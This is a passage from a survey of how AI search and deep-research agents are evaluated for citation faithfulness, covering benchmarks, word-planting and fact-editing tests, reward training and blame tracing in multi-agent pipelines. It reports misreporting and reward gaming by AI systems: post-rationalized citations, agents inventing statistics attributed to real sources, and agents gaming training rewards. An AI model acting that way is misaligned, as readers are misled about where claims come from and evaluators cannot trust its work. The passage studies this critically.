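| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1 | 5.6 | 58.0 |
| Perplexity search | 83.4 | 81.6 | 49.0 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 62.1 |

Perplexity's deep research mode was much less overconfident than its ordinary search, but most of its answers were still one-sided. Copilot's answers were almost always one-sided but never overconfident, so cautious wording does not show that an answer is balanced.

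A striking number of answers failed, given that a single opposing statement is enough to count as balanced. But someone who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels has asked for one side. The evidence on some questions is also lopsided, and a good report would reflect that. The score measures whether an answer mentions both sides, not whether it represents the evidence fairly.

*DeepTRACE* also separates two kinds of citation error that FACT treats alike. If a statement cites the wrong page but another listed page supports it, the system only needs to move the citation. If no listed page supports it, the system needs a new source or should drop the statement. To distinguish these cases, an LLM judges whether each source in the answer's list supports each statement, including sources that the statement doesn't cite. In an example from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, four of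 an answer's seven citations are correct, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The full comparison finds ten places where a listed source supports a statement, so "citation thoroughness", the share of available support that the answer cites, is 4/10.

Some of the published figures for this part look doubtful. For three of the seven configurations in the deep research results, the percentages of relevant and unsupported statements add up to 100, although nothing in the definitions requires this. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. The judge's verdicts on support correlated at only 0.62 with human labels on a set of 100.

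### DRACO and the choice of sources

A supported claim may still rest on a poor source. Rao and colleagues found that 18% of the URLs GPT-5.1 cited when answering expert-written questions led to Reddit. For a question about a company's finances, an expert would want the annual report instead.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, includes this kind of judgement. Its 100 tasks are based on real requests to Perplexity's deep research product. Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, helped write a rubric for each task, with 39 criteria on average. About half of the criteria concern facts that the report should contain, and about five concern citation quality, mainly whether the report cites the right primary sources.

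An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults such as dangerous medical advice. The score is the total weight of the criteria the report meets, divided by the total positive weight, with a minimum of zero. *DRACO* also reports an unweighted pass rate. If a task had three citation criteria worth 10, 3 and 2 points, and a report missed only the first, its pass rate would be 67% but its score would be 33%.

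| System | Overall score | Citation quality score | Citation quality pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | 70.5 | 64.6 | 75.1 |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.5) | 67.2 | 62.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8 | 56.2 | 67.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1 | 45.8 | 60.4 |

The best system therefore earned about 65% of the available credit for citation quality. Its pass rate was about ten points higher, which suggests that the criteria it missed tended to be the more important ones.

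Perplexity built the test, and its own product ranked first. The task selection seems to have worked against the company. The tasks drew on requests that had left Perplexity's users dissatisfied, and experts had to revise a task or its rubric if Perplexity's product scored above 90% on it. But tasks from Perplexity's users may resemble what the company has tuned its product for.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. The top system scored 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4 with GPT-5.2 and 75.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top two places stayed the same across judges, but some lower places changed, although *DRACO* describes the ranking as stable. OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by five points with Gemini as the judge and lost to it by nine with Claude Sonnet. Steel.dev warns that its table of later *DRACO* results combines scores from three different judges, and that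 the choice of judge can shift a score by 10 to 25 points.

*DRACO*'s judge compares the report with the rubric, and the published procedure has no step that opens the cited pages. A report could apparently earn credit for citing a company's annual report next to a figure that isn't in it. FACT checks whether cited pages support the report's claims, but it gives the same credit for a forum post as for an official document, so the two methods complement each other.

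### Grading against a web that changes

Every test that checks cited pages needs a rule for pages that won't load. Onweller and colleagues count blocked and paywalled pages as broken links. Rao and colleagues don't count a page as broken if the site refuses access (error 403), because many sites refuse automated visitors but open normally for people. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues couldn't read about 15% of the pages and left them out of the calculations that needed the page text.

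These choices can change a score considerably. Suppose a report has 100 citations. The cited pages support 70 of them and don't support 15, and the grader can't open the pages for the other 15. Citation accuracy is 70% if those last 15 count as failures and 82% if they are left out.

Treating blocked pages as failures also penalises some good sources. In the expert-question part of their study, Rao and colleagues were refused access to between 7% and 17% of addresses, depending on the model, and most of these belonged to academic publishers. When they opened such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live. An agent that cites journal articles could therefore score worse than one that cites blogs. Reddit causes a similar problem because it limits automated requests. The researchers assumed that GPT-5.1's Reddit links worked, and found that 8.5% of its links were broken. Counting all the Reddit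 links as broken would have raised that figure to 26.7%.

Pages also change or disappear between the agent's visit and the grader's. FACT rated 6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's citations as unsupported, but Rao and colleagues later found that a larger share of its URLs, 8.5%, didn't work at all. The studies count slightly different things, but some pages may have disappeared between the two studies. Or FACT may have excluded pages it couldn't fetch; Du and colleagues don't specify whether it did.

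Edited pages are harder to notice than missing ones. If a news site corrects a figure after the agent reads the article, the grader will mark an accurate citation as unsupported. A later edit can also add a claim that the agent got wrong or made up, so the grader marks a bad citation as supported. A fixed collection like the one in BrowseComp-Plus avoids both errors, but commercial agents normally search the live web. For them, the grader would need a copy of each page as the agent received it.

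### What the finished report leaves out

Du and colleagues grade the finished report because commercial agents don't reveal how they search and reason. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), which builds on their tasks, points out that the report alone is a poor measure of how well an agent searches.

For example, an agent might see only a two-line preview of an article and fill in the rest from memory. FACT still gives it full credit if the article supports the agent's sentence, though relying on memory this way will probably fail more often on other questions.

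Omissions are equally hard to interpret. *DeepTRACE* can show that a report gives only one side of a debate, but not whether the agent looked for the other side. An evaluator needs the run log to find that out, or to trace where an unsupported sentence came from.

The low rate of invented web addresses from OpenAI's agent has no confirmed explanation. Rao and colleagues suggest the agent may only be able to cite pages it has visited, but they couldn't check this without access to its internal workings.

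## Testing whether a system used the source it cites

The benchmarks covered so far mostly compare a finished answer with its sources, so they can't detect post-rationalization, where a model answers first and finds a source afterwards. Checking that the model opened the page helps, but a model can open a page without using it. Researchers therefore run a model twice, changing what it reads between runs, and check whether the answer or the citation changes.

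### What citation faithfulness requires

Wallat and colleagues give a formal definition. Suppose a model retrieves a set of documents *A* and writes a statement *s* that cites document *a*. The citation is faithful if:

1. *a* is in *A*;
2. *a* supports *s*;
3. *a* causally affected *s*.

Requiring *a* to be in *A* rules out citations that software finds after the model has written its answer, as ALCE does for answers that ChatGPT writes from memory. A source found this way may support the sentence, but it can't have affected what the model wrote.

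Causal influence is the difficult part to test. Wallat and colleagues name two things that should hold if a citation is faithful:

- **Changing the source:** if someone alters the relevant information in *a*, the model should change its statement or reach it another way, such as from another document or from memory.
- **Adding irrelevant text:** if someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

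### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues first have a model answer a question from retrieved passages, with citations. They then copy a few words of a cited statement, append them to a different passage, and run the model again. If the model now cites the edited passage for that statement, they count the citation as post-rationalized.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. The summary doesn't mention the film, and the added words stop before naming the role.

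Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write cited answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, and the model received five passages for each. How often the citation followed the planted words depended on where they were:

| Passage that received the words | Model cited it |
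|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% |
| Passage the model had marked as relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized. That is a strong reading, because the edit may induce the model to change its citation in a way that ordinary passages would not. A changed citation shows that matching words can determine what the model cites, but the model may still have taken its original answer from the passage it first cited.

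### A control without the planted words

A model might have cited the edited passage even without the planted words. Wallat and colleagues call for control settings in future work, and Khan and Bhuyan added one. They measure how often the model cites the same passage without the planted words, and subtract:

> Attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

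For a retrieved passage that the original answer didn't cite, the control rate is necessarily zero. Removing the planted words restores the original text, and because the model always picks its most probable next word, it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage for the statement.

A test that plants words in a random passage needs an actual control run with the same passage but no planted words, because inserting the passage itself changes the context. Khan and Bhuyan found that the models they tested cited a random passage without planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases in total.

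Omitting the control can badly mislead when the test uses passages cited for something else. A loose measure counts a citation anywhere in the new answer, so its control rate is 100%, because the test picks passages that the answer already cites. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in all 69 cases without the planted words and in 58 (84%) with them, so the attributable rate is about −16 percentage points. Without the control, the 84% would look like rampant post-rationalization.

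Khan and Bhuyan's main measure is stricter because it counts only the citation on the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original statement. Under this measure, the control rate for passages cited elsewhere falls to almost zero, and the attributable rates are between 10.6% and 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues also describe checking citations for the selected statement, so the 100% control rate doesn't mean their 55% is an artefact.

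These are the strict attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent:

| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited passage | Random passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 |

On the first three datasets, which use Wikipedia, about one citation in eight moved to the retrieved but uncited passage. The rate was lower on RAGTruth, which has web text and longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences explains it. Either way, a rate from one dataset is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

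### Why the two studies differ

On Natural Questions, Khan and Bhuyan's 14% is much lower than Wallat and colleagues' 57%. The control can't explain this, because it subtracts nothing when the passage is one that the model had left uncited. But the studies also differ in several other ways:

- **Model:** Command R+ is about 15 times larger than the Qwen model and has special training in citation.
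- **Planted words:** Command R+ marks the exact phrase each citation covers, usually two to four tokens, and Wallat and colleagues planted that phrase. Qwen doesn't mark phrases, so Khan and Bhuyan planted the four consecutive words with the most characters.
- **Passages:** Wallat and colleagues used passages that Command R+ had itself marked as relevant, whereas Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited.
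- **Number of citations:** Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the edited passage and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model had to switch.
- **Filtering:** Wallat and colleagues counted only the reruns in which the old statement reappeared, which was 63–70% of them. Khan and Bhuyan counted every rerun.

Khan and Bhuyan rejected the filter because the chosen words reappear in 60–74% of answers even when nobody has planted anything. But filtering can explain only part of the gap, because counting only the answers that repeated the words would raise 14% to roughly 23%, even if every citation that moved was in one of those answers.

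The two studies' figures for random passages are close, at 12% and 10.8%. The lower figures therefore don't refute the original result. Someone would have to run both procedures on the same model to find out what causes the difference.

### Why passing the test isn't enough

A faithful citation should stay where it is when someone plants words in another passage, but staying there is not enough to show that a citation is faithful. Suppose a model learned in training that Ledger played the Joker, writes the answer from memory, and then reads the passages carefully to find one that confirms it. It would cite the Ledger article with or without the planted words, so it would pass the test even though the article had no effect on the answer.

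Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising models in training when their citations follow planted words. This would probably make models harder to fool with matching words, but a model could also avoid the penalty by getting better at finding a passage that confirms an answer it has already chosen.

Failing the test isn't conclusive either. The edited passage does contain the planted words, and Khan and Bhuyan's prompt instructs the model to answer only from the passages. A model that cites the edited passage could therefore be following that instruction, and Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how often this happens. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that their test depends on the added words not changing how the model arrives at its answer.

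### Changing the fact in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test whether a model's answer changes when the source passages do. They find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original, they conclude that it answered from memory.

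When the release year of the first iPhone was changed to 1967 in the source passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered "June 29, 1967", with citations. This answer is false but faithful to the source. When the start of the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866, the model still answered 1037 and cited passages that no longer gave that date.

The tests covered six models, mainly on ASQA. The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, with 8.2% for the 7B Qwen model and 13.3% for the 14B one. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages. Readers therefore can't rely on missing citations to identify claims from memory.

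These rates depend on which text the researchers change and by how much. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When they changed the titles too, the 7B Qwen model's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model kept its original answer in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years off, and in 16.3% when it was more than a century off. It may be reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date. The 14B model sometimes reported the false date and added that it looked wrong.

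Abbas and colleagues also tested whether entailment models could detect the claims that came from memory, and the entailment models did no better than chance. They attribute this to a model answering from memory and then picking a passage that agrees with it. But that can't explain their result, because the edit had removed the original number from every passage. A good checker should have noticed the conflict, so the result is better evidence that these entailment models handle numbers poorly. Their argument does hold for unedited passages, where an answer from memory and the cited passage can agree completely.

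That agreement also limits the editing test. The 7B Qwen model could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the false number in 191 of them. A model may therefore follow a passage even when it could answer correctly from memory. But the test only shows this for passages edited to contradict the model's memory. The two usually agree, and the test can't show which one the model relies on when they do.

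### Looking inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that inputs and outputs alone can't establish faithfulness, so researchers need to examine the model's internal computation. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how this changed its tendency to start a citation.

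In one example, the question asks for Uganda's capital, which the document gives as Kampala. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The model seems to mark a name that appears in both the document and the question, and whether it cites the document seems to depend heavily on that mark.

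The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences on its decision to cite, though it should have been if that decision depended on how the model produced the answer. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in a separate process that runs alongside answering. This remains a hypothesis, because they didn't trace how the model produces the answer and so can't say how much the two processes overlap. They also studied only one small model, mostly with a single document at a time.

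### Agents trained to give correct answers

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their final answer to a question matches the known one. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this also makes citations more faithful. They compared three such agents with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model all three started from. The table shows how much each agent's attributable rate differed from the base model's, in percentage points. A negative number would be an improvement.

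| Agent | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | −1.2 | +4.3 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| ReSearch | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| R-Search | +0.7 | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

No agent improved detectably. The only statistically significant difference is on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse than the base model. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its search, not only correct answers.

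The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. The base model's rate on Natural Questions was 14%, so the study could have missed an agent that cut this rate by a third. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages, which makes the comparison fairer but tests the agents outside the setting they trained for. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' rates on that dataset come from partly different questions.

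Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, left searching on. They started with a 30-billion-parameter agent that had learned from example searches, and trained it further in two ways. One version got a reward only for correct answers. The other got an extra reward, when its answer was correct, for each fact in the question that its cited pages supported and that connected to the answer. They then compared the agents on BrowseComp questions that all of them could solve, which contained about ten facts each:

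| Agent | Pages cited | Facts supported by cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Extra reward for supported facts | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the evidence worse, because the agent learned to find an answer from the last few clues without checking the others. The extra reward didn't reduce accuracy. On the full BrowseComp benchmark, the agent with the extra reward answered 17.9% of questions correctly, compared with 16.0% for the agent rewarded only for correct answers. The evidence scores measure support, so they can't show whether the agents used the pages they cited.

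### VERITAS and the agent's written reasoning

Search agents usually write out their reasoning between searches. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, check whether this reasoning fits what the agent does. They measure how often a search follows from the reasoning before it, how often the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the results, and how often the final reasoning contains the answer. An LLM judges the first two, and a text match checks the last. These are some of their results on HotpotQA, in percent:

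| Agent | Answer accuracy | Search fits reasoning | Reasoning uses results | Reasoning contains answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for format | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA-7B | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch mostly ran searches that matched their reasoning. Their larger problem was that they often ignored or contradicted what they found. Xu and colleagues describe all the agents they tested as good at matching searches to reasoning, but DeSA's 25.6% contradicts this. The agents' accuracy was similar despite these large differences. The version of Search-R1 with a format reward often moved on to its next query without discussing the results of the last one, yet it was just as accurate as the ordinary version.

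Xu and colleagues then built VERITAS, a training method that adds rewards for faithful reasoning to the reward for a correct answer. When they rewarded Search-R1 for using its search results, its score for doing so rose from 60.8% to 69.7% on average across seven datasets, and its accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. A smaller model, trained to imitate an LLM judge, supplied this reward and also scored how well the agent used its results. The gain in accuracy doesn't depend on that model, but some of the gain in the other score may come from the agent exploiting the model's mistakes, as happened when Gao and colleagues used ALCE's metric to choose answers.

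Rewarding the use of results from the start of training raised that score further, to 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. Xu and colleagues think the agent had learned to game the reward, so they introduced the reward gradually after a period of training on correct answers alone.

VERITAS scores the written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. It also doesn't check citations, so it wouldn't detect an agent that discusses one page accurately in its reasoning but cites a different page in its answer.

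## Tracing an unsupported sentence to the agent that introduced it

A deep research report can contain an unsupported sentence because a search tool returned fabricated information, or because the agent that wrote the report dropped a citation. The two errors look the same to a reader, but a developer would have to fix a different part of the system for each. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses run logs to find the agent responsible.

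They studied three open-source systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which held the top three places on DeepResearch Bench's open-source leaderboard in May 2026. All three pass information along a similar chain. A searcher condenses the pages a search engine returns, a researcher writes cited notes from this material, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the chapters before the orchestrator edits them.

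### Testing each agent against its own input

Citation recall normally compares a sentence in the report only with the pages it cites. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare what each agent wrote with what it received. They assume the input is true and correctly cited, so they don't blame an agent for mistakes it inherited. Each agent must stay faithful to the cited input, carry the citations forward, and leave uncited input alone.

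For each sentence, an LLM judge (GPT-5 mini) copies out every passage in the agent's input that supports it. The sentence then goes through four checks, and the first one it fails determines the type of error:

1. **Hallucination:** the passages together don't fully support the sentence.
2. **Uncited input reliance:** the passages support the sentence, but only with the help of some that have no citation. For example, an orchestrator took a claim about inspecting a model's attention patterns from an uncited part of a researcher's note.
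3. **Uncited output:** the cited passages are sufficient, but the agent's sentence has no citation. One orchestrator restated a note about Berkshire Hathaway's major holdings and dropped the note's citation to the company's 1992 shareholder letter.
4. **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has citations, but not all the ones it needs. A researcher cited a PwC press release for the firm's $1 billion investment in AI and added that this was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The percentage came from other documents, which the researcher didn't cite.

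A hallucination in this sense can be true. In a sentence about what Japanese consumers will pay for safer food, an orchestrator added points that weren't in its notes, but some of those points are in the study it cited. The model's training data may have covered the subject.

Some searchers also pass on snippets copied word for word from a page. For these, the judge only checks whether the page supports the whole snippet, since taking a passage out of context can change its meaning.

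### Following one sentence backwards

One AI-Q report has a sentence about the US Space Force's work in cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. It mentions plans to add tracking data to shared databases, and cites three articles. Hirsch and colleagues trace it as follows:

1. **The report:** the cited articles don't support the plan to share data, so the trace begins.
2. **The orchestrator:** the plan was in a researcher's note, with citations. The orchestrator summarised the note faithfully and kept its citations, so it passes.
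3. **The researcher:** the note restates an answer from the searcher and attaches the web addresses that came with it, so the researcher passes too.
4. **The searcher:** its answer contains commitments to share the data with military and civilian users, but none of the pages it summarised mention them. This is a hallucination, and the trace stops here.

The searcher in this case is Tavily, a commercial search service that writes a short answer from the top three results of each search. Its answer contained an invented claim, which two other agents then passed on to the reader with links to real articles.

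AI-Q's own citation check wouldn't catch this error because it doesn't compare the cited page with the sentence. According to Nvidia's *Deep Researcher Agent*, the software records every web address that the search tools return and deletes any citation that doesn't match one.

If a sentence rests on several passages from different agents, the trace branches and can find more than one error. If every agent on a branch passes, the trace ends at the original web page without finding an agent at fault.

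Rewriting can also make an inherited error harder to notice. In another AI-Q run, a researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling changes to a Google computing cluster, including commands that aren't in the official documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced this to a general remark about scheduling and kept the citation. A reader would have had more reason to doubt the invented commands than the general remark.

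The log holds the text of each page as the system retrieved it, so Hirsch and colleagues don't need to fetch the pages again. This avoids the problems that blocked and edited pages cause in tests of finished reports.

### Error rates in the three systems

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 English tasks from DeepResearch Bench and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each task. The table leaves out AI-Q's planner and the copied snippets.

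| System | Agent | Model | Sentences with a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, several pages at once | Tavily's service | 62.0 |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8 |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9 |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, one page at a time | GPT-5 nano | 0.9 |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6 |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6 |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8 |
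| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, one page at a time | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9 |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0 |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5 |

Agents that condensed a single page made far fewer mistakes than almost all the others. Even GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model here, condensed single pages nearly perfectly. AI-Q's copied snippets, which also come from one page each, had a mistake rate of only 3.8%.

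The traces of unsupported sentences in the finished reports gave these results, in percent:

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7 | 84.7 | 31 |
| MS-Agent | 28.5 | 52.6 | 11 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 100.0 | 95 |

MS-Agent's low recall is partly a formatting problem. Its agents cite one another's notes by internal codes, and some of these codes end up in the final report. Hirsch and colleagues don't count them as citations because they mean nothing to a reader. Since each note lists its sources, software could presumably convert many of the codes into web addresses.

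TrajectoryKit's problem is more serious. Its orchestrator often made up precise statistics and attributed them to real sources that don't contain them. TrajectoryKit still scored competitively with MS-Agent on RACE, DeepResearch Bench's measure of report quality.

### Why the orchestrator gets most of the blame

AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences and its researcher in 70.8%, but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports started with the orchestrator. These figures are compatible because the first two are shares of each agent's own sentences, while the third is a share of the errors in the final reports.

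Suppose AI-Q's reports contain 100 sentences that need a citation. With a recall of 58.7%, about 41 of them lack support. If each has one traced error, about 35 of the errors started with the orchestrator and 6 with the researcher. We'd expect about 35 from the orchestrator's own mistake rate, since it writes every sentence in the reports. Surprisingly few errors came from the researcher.

One reason is that the report doesn't use everything the researchers write. Some of the researchers' mistakes may also be harmless to the reader, because a detail missing from a researcher's input can still appear on the cited page.

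The tracing rule also shifts blame towards the orchestrator, because the trace works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent that failed. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator repeats it without the citation, only the orchestrator is blamed. The same happens if the researcher omits a citation and the orchestrator uses the uncited claim. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator made the last mistake. Fixing the orchestrator wouldn't remove all of them, because some of those sentences could still contain a claim that a researcher invented.

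Choosing one agent to blame is also difficult for other kinds of failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the steps that caused failures in 289 runs. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of what the system should have done. For example, one expert might expect the system to search the web first, while another would let it start with code.

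Many tests of methods that automatically assign blame nevertheless accept only one answer. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *BLADE* (2026) reports averages of 66.8% for agents and 57.6% for steps with a newer method, though on a different mix of failures. Hirsch and colleagues address an easier problem because they consider only citation errors and define in advance what each agent must provide to the next.

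### Model strength and position in the chain

Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher but only 31% of those by its orchestrator. In MS-Agent, they made up 92% of the researcher's mistakes and none of the orchestrator's. Both systems gave the orchestrator a stronger model than the researcher, so these figures don't show that agents near the end of the chain are inherently more faithful.

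TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and hallucinations accounted for most of the mistakes at every stage. Hirsch and colleagues think the model's capability is the more likely explanation, but acknowledge that they haven't separated its effect from that of the agent's role. That would require running one system with the same model in every role, then repeating the test with a stronger model.

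This comparison also depends on how the method assigns citations. MS-Agent's notes list their sources together instead of citing them sentence by sentence, so the method treats each sentence as citing the whole list. It treats TrajectoryKit's researchers as citing every page they found. Citation errors by these agents are therefore hard to detect, which raises the share of their recorded mistakes that are hallucinations. AI-Q's researcher and orchestrator both cite with numbered markers, so the contrast between them is more reliable.

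### Two repairs to AI-Q

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q. The first replaced the researchers' notes with the raw snippets from the pages the notes cited, so the orchestrator no longer depended on the least reliable agent. The second kept the notes and added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use information without citations. They tested each change separately on all 50 English tasks. The figures after ± are standard errors.

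| Version | Report quality (RACE) | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 52.6 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without a noticeable loss of quality. Hirsch and colleagues call the improvement substantial, but chance could easily produce a gain of this size if the versions were independent samples, because each difference in recall would then have a standard error of between five and six points. The versions ran on the same tasks, so comparing them task by task might give a clearer answer, but the published results don't include that comparison. The original system's recall also varied by about six points with the choice of tasks, from 58.7% on the first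 20 to 64.5% on all 50.

The strongest evidence is for the effect of snippets on precision, which rose by 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.6 points under the same assumption.

The added instruction changed the kinds of mistakes the orchestrator made. Uncited output fell from 48% of its errors to 13%, while other citation errors rose from about 22% to 47%. Part of that rise is automatic, because reducing one type of error increases the share of the rest. But the total number of errors seems to have fallen too little to explain all of it. The orchestrator may have started citing sources for sentences it would have left uncited before, without those sources always supporting the whole sentence.

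A more thorough repair would attach evidence to each claim whenever one agent passes it to another. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this by sending unsupported claims through a chain of five small models, each of which wrote a summary for the next. The final version kept the original meaning for 31% of claims when the models passed on only text, and for 96% when they passed on a structured record with the claim, its source, its evidence and a label showing whether it had support.

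That is a large difference, but the task was artificial. The record had a separate field for the claim, so a model could do well by copying it, whereas a researcher in AI-Q has to combine and condense several sources. Cao and Dou also didn't test which parts of the record helped.

Passing information through more models doesn't always make it worse. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports that a hallucination score fell from 0.42 to 0.27 along chains of three larger models that refined one another's answers, though factual consistency also fell slightly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), leading models damaged an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 rounds of editing. The effect probably depends on the task and on what the models can check their work against.

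### How reliable the traces are

To validate the method, two annotators labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q's reports, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the first two was 0.71, which is fairly high. The method's label matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. For 75% of the relevant sentences, the method and the annotators chose the same supporting passages, which determine where the trace goes next.

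The 76% comes from only 50 sentences, so its margin of error is about 12 points. Hirsch and colleagues argue that checking the labels and the passages is enough to validate the whole trace, because moving from one agent to the next requires no further judgement by a model. But the annotators saw only sentences from the final report and the orchestrator's input, not the searcher or researcher steps or anything from MS-Agent or TrajectoryKit. An error in one local test can also send the trace to the wrong agent or stop it too soon.

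The judge's instructions are also fairly lenient for most of the support checks. They count information as "fully supported" if most of it is supported, whereas the "according to this source" test requires support for all of it. A sentence could therefore change slightly at each handoff and pass the check each time, even if its source doesn't fully support the final version.

The method covers only running text, so it misses errors in tables, where reports often put their numbers. It also needs a complete log of what each agent received and wrote, and separate software to read each system's log format. Outsiders can't apply it to a commercial agent that publishes only its finished reports.

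The results for AI-Q may also date quickly. In the version that Hirsch and colleagues tested, the orchestrator wrote the final report. In a later version of Nvidia's *Deep Researcher Agent*, a separate writer produces the report from the notes and the captured sources. The researcher's default model has also changed, from Nemotron Nano to the larger Nemotron Super. If the new design still produces the errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced to the orchestrator, most of them would now come from the writer.

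## Judging an agent's whole run: TELBench, TRACE and MiroEval

Hirsch and colleagues start with an unsupported sentence in a finished report and look for the agent that introduced it. But an agent can go wrong without leaving such a sentence, for example if it settles on an answer before checking it and the answer happens to be right. Three benchmarks from 2026 therefore grade the whole run. In TELBench, an auditor has to find errors that experts marked in the run log. TRACE scores the run with a formula, and MiroEval uses an LLM judge.

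### Harmful steps and harmless detours

To build TELBench, Wang, Feng and colleagues (*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026) ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 hard search questions, with each model in two agent frameworks, for a total of 2,790 runs.

They cut each log into spans, each a series of consecutive steps with one local aim, such as finding candidates or checking a date. A new span begins when the agent changes what it is looking for, which candidates it is considering, or what it is trying to verify, but not when it rewords a query or retries a failed search. Runs in the final benchmark average about 12 spans.

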